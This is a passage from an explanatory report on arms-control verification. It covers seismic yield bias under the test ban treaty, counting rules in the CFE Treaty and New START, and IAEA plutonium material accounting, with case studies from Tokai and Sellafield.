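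Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Kazakh explosions, with individual values from 155 to 195, all above the limit. They argued that an error in the formula or the rock properties was more likely than cheating, since the Soviet Union had nothing technical to gain from testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. Another 0.05 of bias would remove the excess. But with the bias of 0.35 that Sykes and colleagues used, Evernden and Marsh's formula would have given about 233 kilotons for these tests. The two groups agreed that the Soviet Union had complied, but evidently disagreed on the details of the measurement.

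The best argument for a violation applied whatever the size of the bias. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) pointed out that tests at one site share the same bias, so analysts can compare their yields even if the absolute values are unreliable. By its account, Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the early tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. If the later ones were legal, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted level, which the Heritage Foundation found unbelievable. It counted 15 tests substantially above the limit and regarded the 1977 correction as a way to excuse them.

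The increase was real. The maximum magnitude published by Evernden and Marsh rose from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 later, which implies that the yield of the largest tests tripled. But the conclusion follows only if the Soviet Union always tested up to the limit at the Kazakh site. Before 1976 it had held all its large tests at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and it may have taken a couple of years to move its high-yield testing to Kazakhstan. A similar rise had occurred at the Kazakh site in the two years before the treaty.

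The Heritage Foundation added that the warheads on new Soviet missiles would have needed tests well above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh answer that the Soviet Union could have finished testing them before the limit applied. Corrected with a bias of 0.35, the yields of five explosions at Novaya Zemlya before 1976 were 400 to 500 kilotons, which fits the CIA's estimates for those warheads.

The Soviet Union most likely kept to the limit or went slightly over it. The seismic evidence counts strongly against tests at 300 kilotons, but it could not distinguish a 150-kiloton test from a 175-kiloton one.

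### Why a tolerance band would not have helped

A Defense Department official told Senate committees in 1987 that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty in measurement, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that this made cheating sound much easier than it was. If the error is random, a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. The chance is about one in 1,600 that two such tests would both measure that low, and one in 64,000 that three would. The cheater also cannot choose the direction of the error, so a 300-kiloton test might be measured at 450.

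Repeated tests help detect cheating only if their measurement errors are independent. A bias shared by all the measurements can make a compliant country appear to be cheating. Suppose a country fires ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons. If the errors are purely random, the chance that all ten read above 150 is about one in a thousand. With factor-of-two uncertainty and an uncorrected bias of 0.25, the chance is about 80%. An analyst who assumed the errors were random would wrongly see overwhelming evidence of a violation.

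The table shows tolerance bands designed for random error alone. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, an alarm line at 268 kilotons gives a 5% chance of a false alarm for one test at the 150-kiloton limit. If inspectors average the magnitudes of ten such tests, they can lower the line to 180 kilotons and keep the same 5% chance.

| Uncorrected bias | Typical reading of a 150 kt test | One test above 268 kt | Average of ten above 180 kt |
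|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kt | 5% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 200 kt | 20% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 231 kt | 34% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 308 kt | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 411 kt | 89% | over 99.9% |

To widen the band enough to protect an honest party against an uncorrected bias of 0.35 as well, the parties would have had to set the alarm for a single test at about 735 kilotons. If the bias then turned out to be zero, a test of that size, almost five times the limit, would go unnoticed half the time.

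The official factor of two included an allowance for the unknown bias, but analysts had added it to the random error as if the bias also varied from test to test. This is a reasonable way to describe the uncertainty of one reading, but it is misleading when counting how many readings are too high.

A bias in the other direction would have helped a cheater who knew about it. The Soviet Union was well placed to know, since its seismologists had the true yields of its tests and told American colleagues that they could estimate yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2.

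### Calibrating the Soviet site

The United States could have improved its estimates of Soviet yields by measuring the seismic waves from at least one Soviet explosion of known yield. The protocol to the 1974 treaty required each side to supply geological data and the yields of two explosions for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent, partly because the United States could not measure Soviet yields well enough, so the United States did not receive the data that would have improved its measurements. The data might have been of limited use anyway, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check the declared yields. The Heritage Foundation warned that Moscow could supply false ones.

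The Reagan administration wanted to use a system called CORRTEX to take on-site measurements of every test above 50 kilotons. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave expands, it crushes the cable and progressively short-circuits it, which shows how fast the wave is moving. The technicians calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock. The method does not depend on the rock deep beneath the site, but it requires foreign staff and equipment at the test.

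In 1988 the two governments tested the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used existing formulas to estimate the Soviet explosion of 14 September at 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. It was only one explosion, but it directly tested the disputed correction, which applied equally to the recordings of every earlier test at the site.

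The two sides needed an agreed verification system before they could ratify the treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). In June 1990 they signed a new protocol that allowed each to measure the other's tests on site when the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. If CORRTEX, the on-site method, achieved its claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3, a threshold of 187 kilotons would limit false alarms to 5% for a test at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment had used an analogy with speeding tickets to suggest a similar threshold, with a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons needed to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. Under the old uncertainty factor of two, a threshold of 185 kilotons would have flagged a test at exactly 150 kilotons more than a quarter of the time.

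Seismic calibration was cheaper and less intrusive than using a cable at every test, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected it to be about as accurate. But a calibration is valid only for the rock where it was done. Ringdal (1989) compared magnitudes with yields that the Soviet Union had since published and found that the bias differed by 0.13 magnitude units between two explosions in different parts of the same Kazakh testing area. Inspectors who calibrated on one part and applied the result to the other could estimate a 150-kiloton test at about 218 kilotons or about 103, depending on which part they had calibrated.

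## Counting rules in the CFE Treaty and New START

Some arms control treaties limit things that inspectors can count, because counts are less prone to error than estimates. A seismologist's estimate of a foreign bomb's yield may be wrong by a factor of two, but two people who count forty parked tanks should get the same number. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as one item. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, guns and aircraft in this way. New START, signed in 2010, limited nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. Measurement error caused the parties to both treaties little trouble, but they had a great deal of difficulty with definitions.

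### What the CFE Treaty counted

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. Its purpose was to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe more difficult, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022). Each alliance accepted the same ceilings on its equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and no country could hold more than about a third of everything in that zone. The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, gives these limits:

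| Category | Each alliance | Of which in active units | Any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

The treaty defined a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm that could turn through a full circle. That definition contains three measurements, but inspectors did not have to make them in the field. The parties listed the existing models in a protocol, so an inspector only had to recognise the model. Tanks, guns and aircraft of these types counted wherever they were in the zone, with seven exclusions:

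- equipment still in production
- equipment used only for research and development
- historical collections
- decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal
- equipment awaiting export, or under refurbishment for it
- armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters held by internal security forces, such as paramilitary police
- equipment crossing the zone between two places outside it, for up to seven days

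Some of these exclusions were capped. A country could exclude decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal only up to 1% of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. For a country with 1,000 items, the cap was 250, a quarter of its holdings, so the allowance was generous to small armies.

The CFE Treaty set no numerical limit on how much equipment a country could exclude for research. It required only that a country claim the exclusion "in a manner consistent with" its normal practices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a commentary from the American side, gives the example of a country that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500. It puts the burden of proof on the country that claims an exclusion. But the other parties could demand an explanation only if the number was unusually high in more than two successive annual declarations,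 so a country could exploit the exclusion for two years before it had to explain.

### When inspectors found a different number

Every December, each country declared where its equipment was and how much each unit held. Between declarations, the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (Federation of American Scientists' copy) gave it five days to report any change of 10% or more in a unit's holdings in any category. A regiment with 100 tanks could therefore gain or lose nine without reporting the change until the next declaration. The threshold reduced paperwork but did not allow countries to exceed the treaty's ceilings.

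Inspectors checked the declarations on site under the *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists copy). They named the site only after arriving in the country, and the host normally had to get them there within nine hours. At the site, the host first explained any difference between the declared number and the number present. It said where any missing tanks were, and where any extra tanks had come from, when they had arrived and how long they would stay.

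If the difference exceeded 15%, the inspectors could then travel to the place the host had named. Suppose a country had declared 40 tanks at a site. If the inspectors found 33, a shortfall of 17.5%, they could look for the other seven. If they found 35, a shortfall of 12.5%, they could not do so under this rule, although other rules let them visit any site within 200 km in the same military district.

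This 15% threshold determined when inspectors could investigate further. It was not a tolerance on the ceiling itself, so a country one tank over was still in breach. The threshold was also unrelated to instrument accuracy. Tanks go to firing ranges and repair shops, so the number at a site can differ from the declared one for innocent reasons even if everyone counts perfectly.

If inspectors and their hosts could not settle a question on the spot, the inspectors recorded it as an "ambiguity", with the host's explanation and any photographs. The inspectors did not decide whether a country had violated the treaty, but governments could raise the ambiguity in the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed compliance. This gave a compliant country several chances to explain itself before anyone accused it of cheating.

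Inspectors can only count equipment at the sites they visit. Once the reductions were complete, each country had to accept inspections of 15% of its declared units a year. If a country hid surplus tanks in one unit, inspectors choosing units at random would have a 15% chance of visiting that unit in any year and about a 56% chance of doing so within five years. If the country spread the surplus over ten units, inspectors would have about an 80% chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, a study written during the negotiations, lists choices that determine how many inspections are needed, including the desired probabilities of detecting a violation and of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact.

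A country could also hide tanks away from its declared sites. Inspectors could ask to search any area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty.

### Disputes over the CFE definitions

The CFE Treaty achieved its main purpose. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, reports that by the end of the second of three phases the parties had made more than 70% of the required reductions, ahead of the 60% target. That amounted to about 35,000 major weapons. The disputes were mostly about equipment that nobody denied existed.

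The largest problem concerned the edge of the zone the CFE Treaty covered. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal, and it reduced how much equipment the Soviet Union had to destroy, because each country had to destroy only the equipment it declared above its ceiling. For example, a hypothetical country with 20,000 tanks in the zone and a ceiling of 13,300 would have to destroy 6,700. If it moved 5,000 out before the first declaration, it would have to destroy only 1,700 and could keep the other 5,000 within reach by rail. After Western protests, the Soviet government promised in June 1991 to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the items it had moved.

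The Soviet Union also transferred army divisions to its coastal defence forces, and argued that equipment held by coastal defence, naval infantry, civil defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces did not count. The other 21 signatories disagreed, pointing out that the treaty counted equipment by type and place, whichever service held it, and that none of the seven exclusions mentioned the navy. The dispute delayed ratification for several months. In the compromise, the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval, coastal and civil defence equipment towards every ceiling and stay within them, to accept separate limits for the Strategic Rocket Forces, and to apply the other signatories' counting rule in future.

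The flank limits caused a longer dispute. They capped the equipment that each alliance could keep in active units in the north and south of the zone, including Norway, Greece, part of Turkey and four Soviet military districts. The cap for tanks was 4,700. Each alliance could exceed it by up to 459 tanks, or about 10%, through "temporary" deployments, but the treaty set no time limit on them. When the flank limits took effect in November 1995, Russia was fighting in Chechnya and had more armour in the region than the limits allowed. In 1996 the parties agreed to take some districts out of the flank zone, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes. Equipment there stopped counting against the flank limits without having to move.

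An accurate count of the tanks at a site is of little use if the host country can choose the site's boundaries, and inspectors under the CFE Treaty ran into this problem. During early inspections, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz, an American team chief, told his Russian counterpart that Russia's definition of a declared site differed from the one the parties had negotiated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*. In July 1993, Czech officials gave American inspectors a diagram that showed one tank regiment as the entire site and left out the rest of the base. At a Ukrainian base, escorts kept inspectors out of three of a brigade's four battalions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*.

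### New START's limits and inspections

New START set three limits on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, as given in NTI's copy of the *New START Treaty*:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on the deployed missiles or counted for the deployed bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

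For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on board, each of which holds one warhead. The 1991 START treaty had instead assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Under the new rule, a country that removed two warheads from a missile reduced its total by two. Counting warheads does not require measuring the weight of a payload in flight, and New START had no equivalent of the 1991 treaty's limit of 3,600 tonnes on total throw-weight (US State Department, *START Treaty*).

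Under New START, the two sides shared a database and notified each other of changes. Each could also make 18 inspections a year, according to Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could check the number of warheads on a missile. The other eight covered matters such as stored or dismantled weapons. The two sides also agreed to exchange telemetry from five test flights a year, but they relied on it less than they had in their dispute over the SS-25.

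### One warhead per bomber

Under New START, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried or could carry. American and Russian bombers could carry between 6 and 20 nuclear weapons each, depending on the model. The table uses Kristensen's figures from 2010. For bombers, its right-hand column assumes the largest load he gives for each country's aircraft.

| Force | Warheads counted | Actual or possible number |
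|---|---|---|
| 22 American B-52s at one base | 22 | up to 440 |
| 36 Russian bombers at Engels air base | 36 | up to 576 |
| All deployed American strategic warheads | about 1,650 | about 2,100 |
| All deployed Russian strategic warheads | about 1,740 | about 2,600 |

The 22 B-52s used 1.4% of the 1,550 limit under the treaty, but would have used 28% if they had counted at their full load. A country with 60 bombers that could each carry 16 weapons could put 1,490 warheads on its missiles and be exactly at the limit. If it fully armed the bombers, it would have 2,450 warheads, 58% more than the limit, and still comply with the treaty.

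According to Kristensen, American officials said they had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The rule therefore spared Russia an intrusive inspection but produced a large undercount.

Counting actual weapons also left a loophole. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted a bomber's weapons if they were loaded on the aircraft or stored at its base. It then moved many of them to central storage, where they no longer counted.

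Bombers are usually counted leniently because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, which makes them less suited than missiles to a surprise attack. Kristensen objected that the treaty did not limit how many of the 1,550 warheads could be on missiles. A country could use the room it saved on bombers to keep more warheads on fast missiles. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. A side already near the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have had to remove only about 150 warheads to meet even the headline limit.

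### The converted American launchers

The United States had to reduce its launchers and bombers to 800 by February 2018. It removed some from the count by converting them so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons. It disabled 56 missile tubes on submarines, four on each of 14 boats, and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It then declared a total of 800.

The Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the conversions had made these launchers and bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons. If all 97 still counted, the American total would have been 897, or 12% over the limit. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's conversion procedures.

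To address such doubts, the treaty required each side to show the other the first converted item of each type. It also let inspectors check later ones and required nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to be distinguishable. These measures could establish what the Americans had done to a tube, but the two sides disagreed about whether that was enough. They agreed on the number of converted tubes and aircraft, so better measurement could not have settled the dispute.

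### Slack in the definitions

These two treaties are good evidence for counting rules. Counting tanks doesn't introduce a bias like the one in the seismic formula. If a country had 13,300 tanks in the CFE zone, careful inspectors would not count 20,000. They might find equipment in the wrong place, and the protocol gave the host a way to explain it.

By Kristensen's figures, Russia's actual warheads still exceeded the number counted under New START by 49%, and America's by 27%. Few governments would sign a treaty with a tolerance band that wide. A counting rule makes the same gap easier to accept because the gap is legal and both sides know about it when they sign. They can decide whether it is dangerous and ask for something in return, and nobody has to prove afterwards whether an excess was deliberate.

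The parties may not know the size of the gap between counted and actual weapons, however. The bomber rule was public, but without access to the bunkers the United States could only estimate how many weapons were at Engels. That number could also rise without alerting the United States. The gap benefited Russia more, with about 860 uncounted warheads to America's 450. Nitze had warned about this kind of imbalance in the 1980s.

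The two sides could have kept the rule simple with less slack. Kristensen asked why, if they needed an arbitrary number, they had chosen one warhead per bomber instead of ten or twelve. Inspectors would not have needed to enter the bunkers to apply those numbers either. A number above the usual load would even have acted as a guard band, because the count would have exceeded the real total. The difficulty of verification explains only why the number was fixed, and setting it low was a political choice.

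Treaty definitions also go out of date. Evans (2021), in *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START*, says that Russia exploited New START's definitions to field strategically important weapons that did not automatically count. He lists intercontinental cruise missiles and torpedoes among the weapons that a future treaty should cover. New START let either side raise a "new kind" of weapon in a joint commission, but this gave them only the right to start a discussion. A treaty that counted AI chips by listed model would have the same problem whenever a manufacturer released a new model.

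Counting rules work best when the objects are hard to hide, the parties keep the list up to date, and the agreed number is close to the real one or above it. The CFE rule for tanks met these conditions fairly well within its zone, but the New START rule for bombers did not, because its agreed number was far too low.

### After the treaties

Neither treaty now limits Russian forces. Russia announced on 14 July 2007 that it would suspend the CFE Treaty after 150 days, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2023). It withdrew completely in November 2023, and the NATO members responded by suspending their participation.

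New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. Russia and the United States extended it by the full five years in early 2021. The pandemic had already stopped inspections, which never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the central limits, and the United States later stopped sharing its own data.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to do this, and President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Either government could still promise to keep to 1,550 warheads, but the other would find it hard to check. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile, which inspectors counted under the treaty.

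## Nuclear material accounting

Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, but they have to measure plutonium when it is dissolved in acid or passing through a factory as powder, and the totals never quite agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, has had statistical standards for this problem since the 1970s. A country under its inspection may process any amount of plutonium but must account for all of it, so the agency has to decide how large a discrepancy measurement error can explain.

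### The material balance

The method is a form of bookkeeping. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator of a plant takes stock of all the plutonium in it and then calculates:

material unaccounted for (MUF) = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 950 kg. According to its records, 250 kg should remain. If the operator finds 243 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 7 kg.

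The IAEA interprets material unaccounted for (MUF) differently depending on the plant. Where the material stays in separate items, such as the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, the MUF should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. In a bulk-handling plant, which processes liquid, powder or gas, the agency expects a nonzero MUF even if everyone is honest. The MUF can also be negative. In 2005, a reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan, measured 0.6 kg more plutonium than its records showed, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by CNIC, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power.

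The agency compares the MUF with its standard deviation, σ. A MUF of 7 kg is unremarkable if σ is 5 kg and alarming if σ is 1 kg. Poor measurements increase σ, so a careless operator gets a wider tolerance than a careful one. The agency therefore also compares each plant's σ with what a plant of that type should achieve. Its standard is 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for stored waste.

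### Errors in weighing, sampling and analysis

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. To find out how much plutonium has arrived in a batch, the operator measures the volume and density of the liquid in a tank, draws a sample of a few millilitres and has a laboratory measure what fraction of it is plutonium. Multiplying volume, density and fraction gives the mass of plutonium.

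The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the error an ordinary plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve at each step. The agency starts from more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, and outside experts review the results. The values are goals and have no legal force. For the incoming liquid at a large modern plant, they are as follows, with the combined figures calculated here:

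| Step | Random error (σ) | Systematic error (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in the tank | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Density | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Taking the sample | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Laboratory analysis | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All steps combined | 0.37% | 0.30% |

The systematic error in sampling comes from evaporation. The plant uses air to lift the sample out of the tank, and some of the liquid evaporates on the way.

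Random and systematic errors can be similar in size for one batch but very different over a year. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in 200 batches of 40 kg. A random error of about 0.15 kg per batch grows to only about 2 kg over the year, because it partly averages out. A systematic error of 0.12 kg per batch adds up to 24 kg if it stays the same all year.

The plutonium leaves as oxide powder, which is easier to measure. Weighing it adds almost nothing to the error, but chemical analysis adds a systematic error of about 0.15%, or 12 kg over the year. Combining the errors for incoming and outgoing material gives a σ of about 27 kg, or 0.34% of the throughput. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the plutonium in scrap, waste and equipment. For dirty scrap, the target value for sampling error alone is 10%.

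Some of the experts who met to revise the target values in 2010 wanted a single figure for each measurement, but the agency's evaluators needed separate figures for random and systematic error to calculate the error of a sum. The experts compromised by adding a column for the total error. Treating that total as entirely random would put the year's error on incoming plutonium at about 3 kg instead of 24 kg.

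### The significant quantity

The agency uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

Some critics consider 8 kg too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a builder with little technical skill needs 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and a highly skilled builder needs 3 kg.

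The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) that an advisory group in the 1970s recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. For separated plutonium, the agency wants to detect the loss within a month. That may be too late, because the agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks.

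### The large-plant problem

The significant quantity is the same for every plant, but σ grows with the amount of plutonium a plant handles. A plant that processes 8 tonnes a year with a measurement error of 1% has a σ of 80 kg. Under the 3.29σ rule, inspectors can reliably detect a loss from one annual balance only if it is at least about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Diverting 8 kg, or one significant quantity, from this plant would hardly change the balance. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is a MUF of 132 kg, and the plant's MUF would exceed it only about 6% of the time after such a loss.

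| Plutonium processed between balances | Error | σ | Smallest loss reliably detected | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 kg | 1% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |
| 1,880 kg | 1% | 19 kg | 62 kg | 8 |
| 8,000 kg | 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 8,000 kg | 0.34% | 27 kg | 90 kg | 11 |

The 8-tonne plant resembles Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In 1990, long before the plant started up, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that inspectors using annual balances could not reliably detect a loss there smaller than 246 kg.

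The second row of the table uses the amount of plutonium that Rokkasho separated in 2007, during its test runs. CNIC's figures for that year, which cover the plant from the separation stage onwards, show a shortage of only 1.3 kg. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the error was 1%, a plant that had lost 8 kg would still have shown a shortage of 1.3 kg or less about a third of the time. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, CNIC similarly argued about an earlier year that a MUF below one significant quantity means little without the expected error.

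Rokkasho may soon matter more, because it is the only Japanese plant expected to recover plutonium in the 2028 fiscal year. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) projects that the national plutonium stockpile will grow that year from 43.6 tonnes to as much as 45.0 tonnes. With a measurement error of 1%, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 46 kg or more from a throughput of 1.4 tonnes.

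The real measurement error at a modern plant probably lies between 1% and the 0.34% in the last row. The IAEA says that the 1% figure reflects what operators could achieve several decades ago and that nobody has revised it since, while the 0.34% leaves out the hardest material to measure. Because the 1% figure was not revised, it is weak evidence for Lyman, who notes that it stayed the same between 1990 and 2001 and concludes that measurement had hardly improved. Both errors are far too large to meet the goal, since detecting a loss of 8 kg from 8 tonnes with one annual balance would require an error of about 0.03%.

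Lyman also argues that the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports have done since the attacks of September 2001. This would help only a little. If inspectors accepted a 20% false-alarm rate at the 8-tonne plant, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would fall from 263 kg to 199 kg, which is still 25 significant quantities.

### More frequent balances

The operator can reduce σ by closing the books more often, because less plutonium then passes through the plant between balances. If the 8-tonne plant closed its books in each of 50 working weeks, each balance would cover 160 kg. With an error of 1%, σ would be 1.6 kg and the smallest loss the operator could reliably detect would be 5.3 kg, less than one significant quantity.

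Testing fifty times a year also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, a plant with no missing material will set off at least one alarm in about 92% of years. To keep the chance at 5% for the whole year, inspectors have to raise the weekly alarm threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.1σ. This raises the smallest detectable loss to 7.6 kg, which would still just meet the goal.

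Taking stock of a large plant requires emptying and cleaning the equipment, which takes about a week. With near-real-time accounting, the operator instead estimates the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Suppose the tanks and pipes hold 200 kg and the operator can measure it to within 1%. That adds an independent error of 2 kg to both the opening and the closing stock, which raises σ to about 3.3 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 15 kg.

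Weekly balances are also much better at detecting an abrupt diversion, in which someone takes 8 kg at once, than a protracted one. A diverter who spreads the 8 kg over 50 weeks takes 160 g a week, which is a tenth of σ even when σ excludes the error in the pipes. Inspectors therefore also use sequential tests to detect a trend in the successive balances or in their running total. But a persistent systematic error can produce the same trend as a slow theft.

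Such a system can fail in practice, as it did at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2001, officials of its operator, BNFL, and of Euratom, the European inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational". A feed pipe later began to leak, and about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities, escaped into the plant. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to confirm the cause.

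BNFL said afterwards that its accounting was meant to provide overall balances, not to follow material in real time. The accountants still noticed the loss before any safety alarm alerted the operators, but nobody was trying to hide it, as a thief would have done.

### Checking the operator's figures

All these calculations assume that the operator reports its measurements honestly. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the operator takes plutonium, keeps truthful records and hopes that measurement error will explain the shortage. In "diversion into D", the operator falsifies the records so that nothing seems to be missing. D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's.

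Suppose the books say that 1,000 kg should remain, and someone has taken 20 kg. If nobody made any measurement errors, the results would be:

| Case | Operator's closing stock | Inspector's closing stock | Operator's MUF | Inspector's MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 0 | 0 |
| Diversion into MUF | 980 kg | 980 kg | 20 kg | 20 kg |
| Diversion into D | 1,000 kg | 980 kg | 0 | 20 kg |

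Only independent measurements can expose the false records in the last row. Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random. If a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter who wants 8 kg can empty four of them. Under the agency's formula, inspectors must check 528 cans for a 95% chance of picking at least one of the four. The diverter could instead take 8 g from every can. Inspectors could then test any can, but they would have to detect a shortage of 0.4%, which is close to the limit of chemical analysis.

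An operator can also reduce the MUF by claiming that it threw away the missing plutonium. Inspectors call unverified entries of this kind "MUF tuners", so they have to check declared waste as well as the product.

Containment and surveillance avoid much of this arithmetic. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact, they can rely on the last measurement of the contents, and if a camera shows that nobody has moved a container, its contents are presumably still there. These methods do not become less accurate as a plant gets larger. They work best on stored items and less well on liquid in pipes that the operator controls.

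### Plutonium dust at Tokai

The agency may have tolerated a large MUF for longest at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operators noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment. They developed a detector with American experts from Los Alamos to measure the powder in place, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. An uncertainty of 15% on 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium appeared to be dust, the agency could not rule out from these measurements that someone had taken enough for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut open the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and to remove and analyse the dust, but the operator refused.

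The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public in May 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had accumulated as dust inside 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator shut the plant, recovered the material and installed new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

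The operator resolved the discrepancy by finding most of the plutonium. But this took more than two years after the disclosure, against a goal of one month, and the remaining MUF could still have exceeded one significant quantity. No alarm threshold would have been enough, because the agency needed access to the glove boxes and could not get it quickly by itself.

Japan resolved a larger discrepancy mostly by recalculation. In January 2003 the government announced that the neighbouring reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg in total. By April, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported, the government had reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg. It attributed the rest to three causes:

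- 106 kg in liquid waste
- 29 kg lost through radioactive decay into americium
- 12 kg in the discarded metal casings of the fuel

The agency acknowledged that the plant had not measured its waste adequately, but remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003). Lyman doubts that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The explanation is still plausible, since plutonium decays and reprocessing leaves some in the waste. The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8% of the expected total, which is within the agency's standard for a reprocessing plant. But it is also seven significant quantities, so a discrepancy within the standard does not rule out a theft.

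### The dispute over the detection goals

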